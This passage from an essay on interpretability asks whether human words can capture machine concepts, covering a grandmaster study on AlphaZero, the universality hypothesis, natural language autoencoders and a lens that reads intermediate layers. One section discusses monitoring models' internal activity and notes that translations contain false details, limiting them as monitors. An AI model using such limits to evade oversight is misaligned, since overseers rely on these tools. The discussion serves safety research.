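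The study also had no control group of grandmasters who spent the same time studying AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, although it did compare student networks that learned from concept examples with ones that learned from random positions. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this strength are less susceptible to it, and they call the study a proof of concept. The results make it plausible that experts can learn from a machine's examples without a verbal explanation, but they do not establish that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts.

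### Will the vocabularies converge?

The universality hypothesis holds that capable systems that learn about the same world arrive at the same concepts. If it is true, we should need fewer new words for machine concepts. It has some support from chess, where McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's representations, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

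Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another strong chess network. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. It may also mean that the deeper layers store the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect, or no longer need them.

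Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, though a machine can also perform better by calculating more, without new concepts. Adversarial examples are their stronger argument. These are inputs with tiny changes that drastically alter a model's output for reasons people cannot follow.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a more modest optimism. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new data. A network generalises by capturing regularities in the world, which allow shorter descriptions. But a short description may not be understandable. Their example is a zip file, which is no easier to understand than the original. They therefore present the principle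 as a conjecture, though one that the field needs in order to succeed. The principle requires only that people be able to understand a machine's concepts, not that they already have them, so it is compatible with the case for new words.

### Putting internal activity into existing words

Some researchers think that ordinary words already describe most of what networks do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes the working hypothesis that people can understand most individual neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image network were easy to interpret, but after ordinary changes to its design, 99–100% were. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons in language models generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on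 labelled examples. Both results suggest that much of a network can be usefully described, though, as with the letter features, the description may be slightly wrong.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder, an attempt to translate a model's internal activity into words using two copies of a language model. The first copy turns the activity at one token into a few paragraphs of text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. Anthropic explains that researchers use the reconstruction as a test because they cannot check the text directly, since nobody knows what the activity really encodes.

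The reconstruction score is 0 for always guessing the average activity and 1 for a perfect copy. The autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text preserved most of the variation. The score cannot show whether the missing variation is noise or concepts that the text did not express.

The translations have helped researchers diagnose and change model behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The text suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another test, the text indicated that the model planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the text, converted the change back into internal activity, and added it to the model. The rhyme changed as intended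 about half the time.

However, the text can contain false details, such as naming a king who does not appear in a passage about his dynasty. A subtler problem is that training rewards accurate reconstruction even if the words mean something different to the second copy than they do to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduce this risk by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and penalising large departures from that starting point. But the "lack" example shows that models can share an unusual meaning for an ordinary word, and a good reconstruction would not reveal it.

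Another tool, the J++ lens, reads out the concepts at a model's intermediate layers as tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. Because the lens outputs only existing tokens, it can present an unfamiliar concept only through the nearest available words.

Anthropic has made monitoring models' internal activity a higher priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that its interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect internal activity directly. Translations of this activity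 into text contain false details, which seriously limits their use for monitoring. They are good evidence that existing words can convey much of a model's activity, but not that they can convey all of it.

### Alignment with a growing vocabulary

The definition of alignment compares a machine's variables with the concepts a person has at one moment. If the person can learn new concepts, a variable that matches none of their concepts today may match one later. Alignment therefore depends on the time as well as the person, and teachability is a separate property to test. A machine concept is teachable to someone if they can learn it well enough to apply it to new cases.

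A test of whether a concept can be taught needs a control group, which the grandmaster study lacked. Suppose one group of loan officers studies examples of the bank's concept of people who spend less when they earn less, while another group spends the same time studying randomly chosen applicants. If the first group then recognises the concept in 90% of new cases and the second in 70%, studying the concept raised the recognition rate by 20 percentage points.

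A good score would not prove alignment, because people can learn a similar concept instead. Someone who studied the feature for "b near the start" might conclude that it means "begins with b" and still be right about most words. The test should therefore include words such as "able", where the two meanings give different answers.

Tests on machines are also an imperfect substitute for tests on people. All 13 chess concepts had passed the teachability filter with a student network, but the grandmasters did not improve on five of them. A concept that a world champion can learn from a few difficult puzzles may be too hard for a club player. A loan applicant cannot reasonably be expected to take lessons before reading a refusal letter, so a bank that uses an unfamiliar concept would need to describe it in words the applicant already knows.
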